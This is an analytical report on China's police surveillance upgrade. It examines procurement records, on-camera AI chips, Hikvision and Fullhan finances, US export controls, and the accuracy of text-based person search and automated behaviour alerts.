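Two research groups have collected procurement records on a much larger scale. ChinaFile's study covers the years in which local governments built the first generation of the camera network. Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg searched the national government procurement website for notices that contained a surveillance-related keyword anywhere in the text and listed a relevant authority, such as a public security bureau, as the buyer. They found 76,375 notices, posted between June 2004 and May 2020. The annual number grew by nearly 1,900 per cent, or about twentyfold, from 2010 to 2019, according to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*.

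One purchase can produce several notices, as officials announce it, amend it and name the winner. To limit double counting, Batke and Ohlberg made a smaller set of 22,061 contract award notices. A missing award notice does not prove that a purchase fell through, since the buyer may have forgotten to post it or removed it later. Keyword searches also cause errors, because the Chinese name for Safe Cities contains *ping'an*, an everyday word for "peaceful" that appears in many place names.

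The largest errors probably come from missing notices, and the dataset has only 176 entries from Xinjiang. ChinaFile could trace Rmb14.3 billion of spending on purchases that mentioned Sharp Eyes, less than 5 per cent of the analysts' estimate for the whole first generation. The two figures measure different things, but a gap this large suggests that public notices cover only a small part of the spending, and the same is probably true of the AI upgrade.

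Surveillance strained some local budgets more than others. Zhoukou, a city of 11 million in Henan, spent Rmb270 million on it in 2018, almost as much as its education budget. Fengtai, a Beijing district with 2 million residents, spent Rmb127 million, while its education commission spent nearly Rmb6 billion. Fengtai, the richer of the two, spent about Rmb64 per resident on surveillance, compared with about Rmb25 in Zhoukou.

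Kondi's study for C4ADS, published in September 2026, covers a more recent period and maps suppliers in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Tatlow and Feng (2026) report in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* that C4ADS reviewed 346,298 procurement records and found documents by searching for terms the security system uses. Nearly half the records come from Inner Mongolia, mainly because its series begins in 2013, while the main Xinjiang series begins in September 2020. The counts therefore cannot show which region bought more.

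The study is more useful on who buys and who sells. Police are the main buyers in these regions, as they were in ChinaFile's data, and they are buying AI that identifies people by their bodies or faces. They buy largely from Chinese distributors, especially the three biggest telecom companies. Hikvision and Uniview remain major manufacturers despite American sanctions. Kondi argues that sanctions on manufacturers don't reach the distributors. C4ADS (2026) had already proposed in May that Washington add China Telecom and its provincial subsidiaries to the Entity List, its export blacklist.

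Beijing fears separatism or dissent in all four of Kondi's regions, and Hong Kong has its own legal system, so their purchases may not be typical of an ordinary district in eastern China. But Kondi's findings on the role of distributors and telecom companies are fairly secure, because they agree with the contracts from Jiangsu and with what Olcott found in Datong.

### What tenders can prove

A tender is good evidence of what an authority intends to buy, because the authority writes it for suppliers, who will hold the buyer to the details, rather than for the press. Some tenders name manufacturers, but even repeated mentions of a brand do not prove that it got the order. A 2026 tender from Nanning, in southern China, names Hikvision, Dahua and Uniview as reference brands for a server upgrade but allows equivalents.

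Budgets are an imperfect guide to what police pay, because bidders may not exceed them and the final price is often lower. A budget can also be almost meaningless. The Shawan notice listed a budget of zero, but according to its annexes a public-private partnership would pay an estimated Rmb105.1 million. A signed contract like Changzhou's is better evidence because it records the agreed price of each part.

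Installation is harder to confirm, but maintenance contracts can help because they cover cameras that are already in place. Jintan's maintenance contract for 3,008 devices is stronger evidence of installation than any invitation to supply equipment, though some of the devices may have been broken when the contractor took over.

Tenders are least useful for judging accuracy. Minhang's specification details what the software should detect and for whom, but its list of functions sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false alarm rate (the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged). A supplier could deliver every function on the list even if the software sometimes mistook a hug for a fight. Some specifications do include accuracy targets. ChinaFile found a notice from Liaoning province that required equipment to recognise car models with 97 per cent certainty by day and 93 per cent by night.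 But anyone can check a car's model, and even then only a test on the street would show whether the equipment meets the target.

Orders to expand a system come closest to showing that police use it, because they describe what is already running. Police in Beihai, a port city in Guangxi, have software that reconstructs people's routes from camera footage. They want to expand it from 3,122 camera feeds to 9,322 and raise its capacity from 7.7 million images a day to 24.5 million. A force would be less likely to triple a system that its officers ignored. But Beihai's police cite both operational needs and the provincial police department's assessment of their work, and the assessment would be a reason to expand the system even if detectives never used it.

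## Cameras, chips and local servers

Police in Beihai want to process 24.5 million images a day. In the first-generation network, cameras sent their footage to central data centres, where most of the computing took place, The Decoder notes. The upgrade moves much of this work to the cameras themselves or to nearby servers, an approach called on-device processing.

### The path of a video frame

A high-definition frame has about two million pixels. At three bytes per pixel and 25 frames a second, a camera produces about 1,240 megabits a second, far too much for an ordinary line. In the old design, a chip in the camera compressed this about 300-fold, largely by recording only what changed between frames, and sent roughly 4 megabits a second to an intermediary server. That server gathered the streams from many cameras and passed them to a data centre, where large processors decompressed the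 video, picked out faces and number plates, and compared them with the police's lists.

In the new design, software in the camera analyses each frame and writes a short record, such as "man, grey coat, walking north, 14:03", with a small snapshot attached. If the scene meets a condition that police have set, the camera adds an alert and a clip. The camera still compresses the full video, but a nearby recorder can store it, and the data centre receives only the records, the alerts and any footage an officer requests.

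With the "AI PCs" that Olcott describes, old cameras still send compressed video, and a new server decompresses and analyses it. The name is confusing because the AI PCs sold to consumers are laptops with AI chips. Hikvision also sells a "security PC", but that machine mainly decodes 16 video streams and shows them on a screen. A new server cannot restore detail that an old camera never captured, so a clouded lens or a blurred face will limit even very good software.

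### Two processors on one chip

The chip in an AI camera combines several processors. An image signal processor removes noise, evens out glare and shadow, and fills in missing colours, because each point on the camera's sensor measures only one. A neural processor then runs AI models on the cleaned-up picture to identify what is in it. The sensor's raw data is already digital, and Olcott's statement that the new chips "convert raw image data into digital information" conflates the two processors' jobs.

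Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications and additions, and a neural processor does thousands of them at once. Makers rate these processors in trillions of operations per second (TOPS). Goke Microelectronics, a Chinese designer of camera chips, lists an 8-TOPS chip for smart devices and a 16-TOPS chip for local computing in its 2026 half-year report. A small model that finds people and cars needs about 10 billion operations per frame. At 25 frames a second, that is 0.25 TOPS, or about 3 per cent of the smaller chip's rated capacity.

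Writing sentences about a scene is much harder, mainly because of memory limits. A language model produces text in fragments, and for each one it has to read nearly all of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. If a model has one billion one-byte parameters and the camera's memory delivers 10 gigabytes a second, the model can write at most ten fragments a second, however fast the neural processor is. Goke likewise writes that a single chip cannot combine large memory, high bandwidth and low cost.

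Cameras also have limited power. The basic standard for powering a camera through its network cable provides about 13 watts for the sensor, the chip and often infrared lamps, while a large data-centre processor uses several hundred watts. The camera's housing is sealed and may hang in the sun, which makes it harder to keep the chip cool.

### Making the models smaller

Engineers can shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely, a method called quantisation. A billion parameters take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 1 gigabyte at 8 bits and half a gigabyte at 4 bits. Quantisation divides each parameter *x* by a step size *s* and rounds the result to a whole number *q*, so that *q* × *s* is close to *x*. The rounding error is at most half a step. If the parameters lie between −1 and 1, the steps are about 0.008 at 8 bits and about 0.14 at 4 bits. Most parameters can be stored with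 the coarser steps without much harm, but the model may lose accuracy on rare or subtle cases, which matter in police work.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. The large model might rate an image as 70 per cent likely to show a person with a bicycle and 25 per cent likely to show a person with a pram. The small model learns to reproduce both the right answer and those percentages, so it learns which things look alike but also picks up the large model's mistakes.

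The cheapest option is a small model that does one thing, such as detecting people inside a fence. It can run all day and call on a larger model only when it finds something. Hikvision's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes combining large and small models this way, and claims that changes to model design and compression have halved the memory its large models need. Storing a model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 would also halve it, so the figure is plausible but not very remarkable.

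### What 175 cameras send in a day

The town of Yaodu, which budgeted for 175 AI cameras, serves as an example. Each camera is assumed to record at 4 megabits a second around the clock. Each is also assumed to produce 3,000 descriptions a day, slightly more than the 2,600 images per camera implied by Beihai's planned capacity, and 20 alerts a day, each with a 15-second clip. The sizes of the text and snapshots are also assumptions.

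| Data | Per camera per day | All 175 cameras per day |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous video | 24 hours at 4 megabits a second | 7,560 GB |
| Text descriptions | 3,000 of 1 kilobyte | 0.5 GB |
| Snapshots | 3,000 of 50 kilobytes | 26.3 GB |
| Alert clips | 20 of 7.5 megabytes | 26.3 GB |

Descriptions, snapshots and clips come to 53 GB, about 1/140 of the continuous video. The average load on the line to the data centre drops from 700 megabits a second to about 5. Almost all of this data is pictures, as the text is only 1/14,400 the size of the video. On streets with ten times as many passers-by, the total would rise to 294 GB, about 1/26 of the video. Twenty alerts per camera is a generous allowance, because the town's police would have to look at 3,500 alerts a day.

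Thirty days of continuous video take up 227 terabytes, against 1.6 terabytes for the descriptions, snapshots and clips. The saving in storage is smaller than the difference between these figures, because police will want the original footage as evidence and most of it will move to local disks rather than be deleted. Hikvision (2026) advertises an AI encoder that compresses the background more than people and vehicles and saves 30 to 50 per cent on average, which would reduce the 227 terabytes to between 113 and 159.

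If cloud storage costs Rmb0.10 per gigabyte a month and a rented processor costs Rmb10 an hour and handles 50 cameras, the town would pay about Rmb22,700 a month to store the video and Rmb28,800 for four processors. Local analysis would cut the cloud bill from about Rmb51,500 to Rmb160, but the town would have to pay for its own disks, servers, electricity and repairs out of that saving. A police force that owns its data centre has no cloud bill to cut, so it saves money only if it can put off buying more central servers.

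These savings also depend on officers leaving most of the video where it is recorded. If they watch all 175 cameras live from a distant control room, the network still has to carry the full 700 megabits a second.

### What Hikvision, Huawei and Dahua sell

Hikvision launched its Guanlan family of AI models in 2023. Its product page, *Guanlan large scale AI models*, lists models for ordinary images, X-rays, radar and optical fibres, as well as multimodal models that link pictures with text. Customers can run them on local devices, in a data centre or across both.

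Hikvision's annual report sorts its AI cameras into four levels. L1 cameras detect moving things and classify them as people, vehicles or animals. L2 cameras also recognise attributes and behaviour. L3 cameras connect images with language, so they can summarise video, and a user can create a new detection function by describing it. L4 cameras are supposed to work out what something is, where it is and what it is doing, and then recommend a response. Hikvision calls this a step from assisting decisions to "autonomous decision-making". The report's examples for the lower levels are mostly lifts, factories and power lines, where scenes are far more predictable than on a street.

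Hikvision (2025) introduced its DeepinViewX cameras for guarding perimeters. The company advertises an analysis range of up to 120 metres, twice its usual range, and 90 per cent fewer false alarms, though that percentage means little without the original rate.

Another camera, nicknamed the Owl, has a wide lens that spots a target and directs a second, movable lens to zoom in and follow it. The camera captures images of a suspected violation, and a server checks them again to filter out false alarms. Hikvision says the system identifies violations in "special operation scenarios" with 95 per cent accuracy. If the camera needs a server to check its images even in those scenarios, it will probably need one in a crowd too.

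Some jobs have to leave the camera in any case. A camera sees only its own view, so recognising that a person on one street is the same one who was on another an hour earlier requires a machine that receives data from both. Searching weeks of footage requires one that stores it. Hikvision sells several sizes of such machine:

- The DeepinMind Pro recorder, for places such as schools and hospitals, searches video by text and raises alerts about people and vehicles. Hikvision counts more than 5,000 projects in China.
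- The AcuSeek host adds these functions to more than 500 existing cameras and groups images of the same person. Over 100 universities and business parks use it, according to the company.
- Disk arrays and servers with graphics processors handle the largest collections, and Hikvision names public security among their markets.

One AcuSeek host could in principle serve all 175 of Yaodu's cameras and still have spare capacity. But the customers Hikvision names for it are campuses, where lighting, crowds and camera positions are easier to control than in a town.

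Huawei also sells cameras and video servers, under the name HoloSens. It designs its own Ascend AI processors, so it depends less on outside chip designers. Customers can install new detection functions on its "software-defined" cameras after purchase. The Ascend 310, which Huawei introduced in 2018 for small devices, performs 16 trillion operations a second on about 8 watts, so the idea of strong local analysis is older than the current campaign. Olcott names Huawei alongside Hikvision as a maker of the new products but describes no police contract for Huawei's equipment.

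Dahua, Hikvision's closest Chinese competitor, announced similar technology in *Constant Evolution for the Intelligent AIoT Future* (2025). The company's Xinghan models also handle vision, language and the two together. Police who want these functions can therefore choose from at least three large Chinese suppliers, and losing any one would not stop the upgrade.

### Shanghai Fullhan's sudden growth

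A person with direct knowledge of the matter told Olcott that Shanghai Fullhan Microelectronics supplies the specialised chips in Hikvision's new products. Olcott writes that the company's financial disclosures show rapid growth tied to the upgrade.

In its half-year summary for 2026, Fullhan reported revenue of Rmb1.46 billion, 113 per cent more than a year earlier, and a net profit of Rmb350 million, up from Rmb23 million. Its revenue for the six months was 87 per cent of the total for 2025. But its operations consumed Rmb87 million in cash, which can happen when a growing company builds up stock or waits for customers to pay.

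The link with police orders is much weaker. Wang Xiaohong's campaign began in 2024, but Fullhan's annual revenue fell in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Shanghai Fullhan Microelectronics Co., Ltd. (SHE:300613)*. The surge began in 2026, and the half-year summary does not break sales down by customer or explain the increase.

Goke's results suggest another explanation. Its sales of vision chips tripled in the same half-year to Rmb1.05 billion, even though Goke says the weak property sector is slowing growth in China's security market. It sees stronger demand abroad and in household cameras. Makers shipped more than 192 million household cameras worldwide in 2025, about 12 per cent more than the year before. That growth alone would not triple a company's sales. Goke's overall gross margin also rose by almost 12 percentage points, so higher prices or a shift to more expensive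 chips probably played a part. Fullhan makes chips for the same markets and may have benefited too. Police orders may also have contributed, but Fullhan's accounts do not show how much.

### What Hikvision's accounts show about police demand

Hikvision, which is ultimately controlled by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, had revenue of Rmb92.5 billion in 2025, almost unchanged from 2024. Net profit rose by 18.5 per cent to Rmb14.2 billion. In its letter to shareholders, management writes that its focus has shifted from revenue growth to the quality of operations, and it lists customers' weakening ability to pay among the main risks.

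Police fall under Hikvision's public service division, which also sells to other government customers. The division's revenue fell by 12 per cent in 2024, to about Rmb13.5 billion. In the first half of 2025 it fell by another 2.1 per cent, to Rmb5.57 billion, and made up only 13 per cent of the company's sales, according to a broker's note on the half-year results. Dolphin Research notes that this decline came despite support from special government bonds. Hikvision's total revenue in the second half of 2025 was about 1 per cent lower than a year earlier.

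These figures rule out a national spending boom on Hikvision equipment in early 2025, but not an upgrade on the scale that Olcott describes. The 12 tenders in the Financial Times are together worth at most about Rmb120 million, or about 2 per cent of the division's sales in that half-year. Lower spending by other government customers could also have offset an increase in police spending on AI. Purchases near Rmb28 billion, the upper estimate for one tender per county-level unit, would be easy to detect because they would equal about twice the division's annual revenue.

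Hikvision says it launched hundreds of products with large AI models in 2025 and plans to market them harder in 2026. Its government sales are shrinking, so it has a strong reason to persuade police that their existing cameras are out of date.

### Why small chips are less exposed to US controls

Two kinds of American export control affect this equipment, one based on the buyer and one on the chip. The US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019 and added Hikvision and Dahua that October over the surveillance of Uyghurs. Suppliers need a licence to sell listed companies American goods and technology, even basic chips. In 2020 Washington also restricted chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology. This hurt Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, until then the leading supplier of camera processors, and left a gap in the market for designers such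 as Fullhan and Goke.

Separate American rules bar Hikvision and Dahua from much of the US market. The companies lose customers as a result, but the rules do not stop Chinese police from buying their cameras.

The controls on advanced chips apply to China as a whole and depend on performance. Under the Commerce Department's October 2023 version, a chip's score is its trillions of operations per second (TOPS) multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence, and chips that score below 1,600 face none of the limits. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre processor from 2020, scores 4,992. If Goke's ratings refer to 8-bit operations, as is usual, its 8-TOPS chip scores 64 and its 16-TOPS chip scores 128.

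The rules count each chip separately. If each of Yaodu's 175 cameras had an 8-TOPS chip, the chips' combined score would be 11,200, more than that of two A100s. The chips could not replace those A100s for training a large model, because they would have to exchange data constantly over slow lines. Analysing video from 175 separate streets requires hardly any such exchange.

Small chips are also easier to make because they do not need the most advanced production lines, which American controls have made hard for China to build. Supplies are still at some risk. Designers like Goke rely on outside factories, and Hikvision warns investors that technology and trade restrictions could disrupt its supplies.

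Larger machines are more vulnerable to American chip restrictions. Hikvision's servers accept both Chinese and foreign graphics processors, and police who lose access to the foreign ones may have to accept slower or less efficient substitutes. Makers also need powerful chips to train the large models that they later shrink for cameras. In *China's security state sells an AI dream* (2025), New York Times reporter Vivian Wang described a police technology conference in Beijing where several presenters admitted that the restrictions had made their plans harder to carry out and promised to find domestic alternatives.

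The American AI company Anthropic, a competitor of China's AI developers, has warned that China could greatly expand AI-powered surveillance by 2028 if the gap in computing power keeps closing, The Decoder reports. That gap matters most for training new models and for analysing huge collections of data in one place. It matters much less for running models on cameras, because a maker can copy a trained and compressed model to any number of cameras without using large processors again.

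## Searching video with a written description

Text search lets police look for someone in recorded video without a matching image, which the older system needed. In Olcott's example, an officer types "a woman wearing a red hat" and a Hikvision system finds the clips that fit.

"Structured" cameras like those in the Datong tender offer something in between. Officers can filter by attributes, but only those the manufacturer chose, so they can't search for a hat if hats aren't on the list. Text search has no fixed list, so officers can use the same software to look for a hat, a wheeled suitcase or a van with a ladder on its roof.

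The software sorts images that cameras have already recorded by how well they match a written description. It does not predict events, and an officer has to know what to search for.

### How a sentence finds a clip

The system does most of the processing before anyone searches. A detector finds the people and vehicles in a frame and cuts out a rectangle around each one. A neural network called an image encoder turns each crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture. Things with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The system stores each embedding with the time, the camera's location and a pointer to the video.

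When an officer types a request, a text encoder turns the sentence into an embedding of the same length. The software compares it with the stored embeddings, ranks them and returns the clips behind the highest scores. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(*t*, *v*) = (*t* · *v*) / (‖*t*‖ × ‖*v*‖)

Here *t* is the sentence's embedding and *v* is the image's. To get *t* · *v*, the software multiplies the first numbers in the two embeddings together, does the same with the second numbers and so on, and adds up the results. It then divides by the lengths of the embeddings so that the score depends only on their directions. The score is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

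Suppose embeddings have only three numbers. The sentence "a woman wearing a red hat" becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0), a crop of a woman in a red hat becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a crop of a man pushing a bicycle becomes (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three have a length of 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing. The woman's crop scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. The man's crop scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the woman's clip comes first.

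Real embeddings are much longer, and no single number in them stands for "hat". *Cross-Resolution Semantic Transfer for Robust Text-to-Image Retrieval in Low-Resolution Surveillance* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system whose embeddings have 512 numbers. At two bytes per number, each crop takes about 1 kilobyte, so Beihai's planned 24.5 million images a day would take about 25 gigabytes. Because the embeddings already exist when a search begins, an officer can also search for people nobody was interested in when the camera recorded them.

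The two encoders have to learn to put a picture and its description in the same place. Ji, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STaG*, set out the usual method, contrastive training. The encoders process a batch of images and captions, and the training procedure adjusts them so that each image moves closer to its own caption and further from the others. For one caption, the quantity to reduce is

loss = −log [ exp(*s*₊ / τ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ / τ) ]

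where *s*₊ is the caption's similarity to its own image, the sum runs over all the images in the batch, and τ is a "temperature" that sets how much small differences count. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right image.

Qian, Yang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.02. At that temperature, if the right image in a batch of two scores 0.48 and the wrong one 0.50, the right image gets a probability of 27 per cent and the loss is 1.31. If training raises the right image's score to 0.52, its probability rises to 73 per cent and the loss falls to 0.31. A change of 0.04 in similarity is thus enough to reverse the ranking, which is a problem when thousands of people look nearly alike.

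### Where a language model helps

Olcott writes that integrating large language models into devices made text search possible. Hikvision's *Network Video Recorders* describes a simpler method. The company's text search, AcuSeek, uses an image encoder and a text encoder trained on a huge number of image-text pairs, such as a picture with the caption "Dog in the snow". Both encoders map their inputs into one shared space, as in the method above. The page also expands LLM as "Large Multimodal Model", so part of the newspaper's claim may come from confusion over the abbreviation.

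The two kinds of model overlap, because developers now adapt some large language models to produce embeddings. But searching video for a red hat does not require a model that can generate text. CLIP, the image-text encoder that much of this research builds on, dates from 2021, before ChatGPT.

A language model is more useful when the request is complicated. An officer might want to find a woman in a red hat who got out of a white van near the station after six and met a man with a suitcase. A single embedding reduces the whole request to one point, which may not preserve who had the suitcase. A language model could split the request into several searches, turn the time and place into ordinary database filters, and keep only the results that are consistent with each other.

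A larger model can also check the best results. In *SA-Person* (2025), a detector crops the pedestrians, a pair of encoders picks ten candidates, and a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text together, reorders them. *Heterogeneous Vision-Language Ensemble with Disagreement-Aware Reranking for Text-Based Person Anomaly Retrieval* (Vu, Tran Thi and colleagues, 2026) used such a model only for the 299 of 1,978 descriptions on which its encoders disagreed. In its largest test, this raised the share of searches with the right image on top from 85.08 to 85.13 per cent, or one more correct search out of 1,978.

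Hikvision (2025) announced its first AcuSeek recorder in June 2025. Its example searches include "person on a phone call", "child carrying a backpack" and "black SUV with round headlights". The company promises answers within seconds and far fewer false detections, but the announcement gives no accuracy rate. In a statement carried by asmag, Hikvision's American branch says that AcuSeek has cut investigations that took 45 minutes of manual review to under 10 seconds. That time can only cover the search itself. An officer who then checks 100 clips for five seconds each needs more than eight minutes, which is still a large saving.

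Hikvision shows AcuSeek in use in factories, shopping malls, business parks and supermarkets. In September 2025 the company added AcuSeek to HikCentral Professional, its management software for medium-sized and large organisations, according to AAP's *Hikvision transforms Hik-Connect 6 and HikCentral Professional with AcuSeek AI-powered video search*. Police versions may differ, but tenders such as Minhang's show that police want the same function.

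### How often the right person comes first

Academic tests give firmer numbers, but they cover other software. Researchers call this kind of search text-based person retrieval. Annotators write descriptions of photographed pedestrians, and the software ranks a set of images not used in its training by how well they match each description. The main score, first-rank accuracy, is the share of descriptions for which the top-ranked image shows the right person.

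The most common test set, CUHK-PEDES, has 3,074 images of 1,000 people, and the descriptions in the full dataset average 23 words. *Generative Retrieval for Unsupervised Text-Based Person Search* (2026) compares 14 methods trained on human-written descriptions, and the best one ranks the right person first in 78.18 per cent of searches. Two other papers report similar scores for their own methods, 76.93 per cent in *ROGLE* (2026) and 77.88 per cent in *Harnessing Weak Pair Uncertainty for Text-based Person Search* (2026). The ICFG-PEDES test set also has 1,000 people, but more than six times as many images. The best method in the comparison scores only 69.22 per cent on it, even though the descriptions are longer.

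Vu and colleagues used a different test, PAB, whose descriptions cover behaviour as well as appearance, such as falling down stairs rather than walking down them. *ICON* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task that is closer to police work. The software receives whole scenes from campus cameras, from a dataset called PRW-TBPS, and has to find the person in the scene before it can compare them with the description.

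| Test | Images searched | Right result first | Right result in first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUHK-PEDES | 3,074 crops | 78.2% | 94.8% |
| ICFG-PEDES | 19,848 crops | 69.2% | 88.1% |
| PAB, standard | 1,978 | 90.3% | 100% |
| PAB, with distractors | 36,773 | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| PRW-TBPS | 6,112 whole scenes | 36.7% | 62.2% |

The low scores in the last row partly reflect strict scoring. A result counts only if the box the software draws overlaps enough with the correct box around the person, whereas an officer would need only the right clip. On a second set of whole scenes, the same software ranked the right person first 58.48 per cent of the time.

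For most of these tests, the last column is the most relevant to police, because an officer can look through ten pictures in under a minute. On CUHK-PEDES, the right person is among those ten about 95 per cent of the time. The software is much better at producing a shortlist than at picking out one person.

Searching is harder on a new set of cameras. Ji and colleagues trained software on CUHK-PEDES and moved it to ICFG-PEDES, where it could learn from the new images but had no human descriptions of them. The best version put the right person first in 50.45 per cent of searches, almost 19 points below the best method trained on descriptions from that set. Police bureaus are probably in the same position, because few would pay people to write tens of thousands of captions for their own footage. Hikvision can train on far more data than a university, so its products may adapt better. *Person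 Re-ID in 2025* (2026) also found that models trained with language were more stable across different settings than models tuned to particular benchmarks, although they ranked first on none of the benchmarks.

### Why a city's footage is harder

A larger collection is harder to search mainly because it contains more people who fit the description. If one image in 10,000 shows a woman in a red hat, a test set of 3,074 images will probably contain no more than the one the officer wants. A day of images in Beihai would include about 2,450 matches. Even a perfect encoder could not identify the one the officer wants, because they would all fit the description.

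Vu and colleagues measured part of this effect. When they added 34,795 unrelated images to the original 1,978, the first-rank accuracy of the same system fell from 90.34 to 85.13 per cent. Wang and colleagues also found that every method they compared became less accurate as the number of scenes grew from 50 to 4,000.

Researchers have studied the effect over a wider range of database sizes in face recognition. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites tests on 1,000 to 64,000 people in which each tenfold increase in the number of people lowered first-rank accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Searches by clothing probably do worse, because strangers dress alike more often than they look alike. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) notes that working systems can hold millions or billions of identities, while research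 benchmarks typically have thousands.

Police can avoid much of this problem when they know where and when something happened. At the rate planned in Beihai, a search of 20 cameras over two hours would cover about 4,400 images, close to the size of CUHK-PEDES, though it would cover more at busy times. The published scores are therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of the number of images when detectives search the streets around a robbery, but they are of very little use for judging a search of the whole city.

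The benchmarks are also easier than real searches because the right person is always in the collection. In a real search, the woman in the red hat may never have passed a camera, but the software will still rank somebody first. A minimum similarity score would remove the weakest matches, but if police set it too high, they would also lose blurred or half-hidden images of the person they want.

### Night, crowds, angles and vague witnesses

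Qian, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of poor images by shrinking the pictures in CUHK-PEDES. A standard system put the right person first in 73.25 per cent of searches with full-size images, but in 55.78 per cent when each person was 32 pixels high and 16 wide. At that size, a hat may be two or three rows of pixels. The researchers' method raised the score to 61.81 per cent. When they added compression, blur, low light and noise, their method's score fell to 57.02 per cent and the standard system's to about 50 per cent.

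These defects were artificial, and real footage of a wet street at night may be worse because street lamps can change the apparent colour of a coat. In *Text-RGBT Person Retrieval*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined ordinary images with thermal ones to make searches less dependent on lighting. Thermal cameras can show a person's outline in the dark, but not the colour of their clothes.

In a crowd, other people hide the details the officer described, and one cropped image may contain parts of two pedestrians. Wang and colleagues list other typical mistakes. Software may match only a bright red shirt and ignore the rest of the description, or mistake black trousers for a black backpack. It may also learn from the background, for instance associating backpacks with pavements.

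The camera's angle matters because the same clothes look different from above. *Text-based Aerial-Ground Person Retrieval* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats searches that mix aerial and ground-level images as a separate problem. A camera on a pole points down less steeply than a drone's, but it may still capture the top of a hat better than a face or shoes.

Better cameras help less when the description is vague. In one failed search in *Multi-modal Reference Learning for Fine-grained Text-to-Image Retrieval* (2025), the description mentioned "long black hair", "all black clothes" and "tennis shoes". The software returned people who matched all three details, but none was the right person. Cases like this may help explain why the best scores on CUHK-PEDES have stayed just below 80 per cent. Witnesses are likely to be vaguer than the annotators, who could look at the photograph while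 they wrote. *LLaVA-ReID* (2025) points out that witnesses rarely give a complete description.

A language model looks most promising here. *Interactive Person Retrieval with On-the-Fly Visual Feedback* (Qian, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested software that used partial descriptions to search 7,373 images of 1,508 people. The software put the right person first in 62.05 per cent of searches. It then showed its best candidate to a simulated witness, who explained how the target looked different and answered a question about a missing detail. After two such rounds, it put the right person first in 80.14 per cent of searches. *Chat-Driven Text Generation and Interaction for Person Retrieval* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses dialogue for the same purpose.

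Police should expect a smaller gain with real witnesses, because the simulated witness consisted of AI models that could consult a detailed written description of the target. A person who saw a stranger run past for three seconds may not remember the shoes, and may misremember them after seeing a picture of someone else.

### What police can do with it

The most obvious use is after an event. If a witness saw a man with a blue suitcase leave a building, an officer can search for that description instead of watching hours of video from every nearby camera. Hikvision also combines text search with an older function, AcuSearch, which starts from a picture of an object and finds that object across many cameras. An officer can type "white car", pick the right one from the results, and use that picture to get a timeline of where else the car appeared. Police still need a number plate, a face match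 or some other record to identify the driver.

Text search can also find people who are on no list, because it needs only a written description, while face matching needs a stored photograph. The same function that finds a lost child with a backpack could find everyone who wore a headscarf near a mosque, or everyone who held up a blank sheet of paper, as protesters against pandemic controls did in November 2022. The public evidence does not show that Chinese police have run such searches, and a sheet of paper may be too small for many cameras to capture well. But Hikvision advertises open-ended searches for objects that people carry, and the method works the same way for a placard as for a suitcase.

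Mistakes in these searches affect strangers who happen to look like the person police are seeking. Even the best method on CUHK-PEDES ranks the wrong person first in more than one in five searches. This does little harm if officers treat the results as leads and check them against other evidence. It is more serious if police stop the person ranked first, especially after a citywide search, because the wrong person may match the description perfectly.

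Hikvision says the same shared space of images and text can also trigger an alarm when a particular person, vehicle, object or event appears, so an officer can use a description before an event as well as after it.

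## Automatic alerts for behaviour and crowds

Behaviour alerts are automatic warnings that a scene shows a listed or unusual behaviour. Camera systems can produce them in three ways. The two older methods apply fixed rules to tracked movement or use models trained on labelled examples of trouble. The third uses a description that an officer writes in advance. *Integrated Perception and Intelligent Applications of Video Image Big Data* (Shen, 2024) presents such software as the third stage of video surveillance. The first stage provided images, the second provided clear images, and the third is supposed to interpret them.

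Olcott names four behaviours that set off alerts but does not say which method any product uses, and one product may combine several.

| Behaviour | Rule on tracked movement | Model trained on labelled events | Description given to a vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic driving | A car goes against the lane's direction or swerves past a set limit | The clip resembles labelled dangerous driving | "A car is weaving between lanes" |
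| Crowd build-up | People per square metre pass a limit | The clip resembles labelled crowding | "People are gathering and blocking the entrance" |
| Unauthorised entry | A person crosses a line drawn on the image | The clip resembles labelled break-ins | "Someone is climbing the fence" |
| Lingering by a bridge | One person stays in a zone too long | Posture resembles labelled crisis behaviour | "A person is alone at the railing and seems distressed" |

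### Rules on tracked movement

A detector finds the people and vehicles, as in text search, and a tracker then links them from frame to frame and gives each one a number. The software compares each track with the limits set for that camera. It doesn't need to be trained on examples of trouble, but an operator has to draw the zones and choose the limits.

Software can detect lingering simply by timing how long a tracked person stays in a zone. If someone enters the zone beside the railing at 14:03 and the limit is five minutes, the software sends an alert at 14:08. But if a lorry hides the person at 14:06 and the tracker then assigns them a new number, the timer starts again.

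To measure crowd density, the software counts the people in a marked area and divides by the area's size on the ground, so 260 people in 50 square metres is 5.2 per square metre. Where bodies overlap too much to count one by one, a neural network can estimate a fraction of a person for each small patch of the image and add up the fractions. The count works the same way for a queue, a concert or a protest. Detecting a build-up also requires a rule about how fast the number rises. The right limit for an alert depends on the place and the hour. For example, Minhang's police want crowd warnings at school gates, where a crowd is normal when lessons end.

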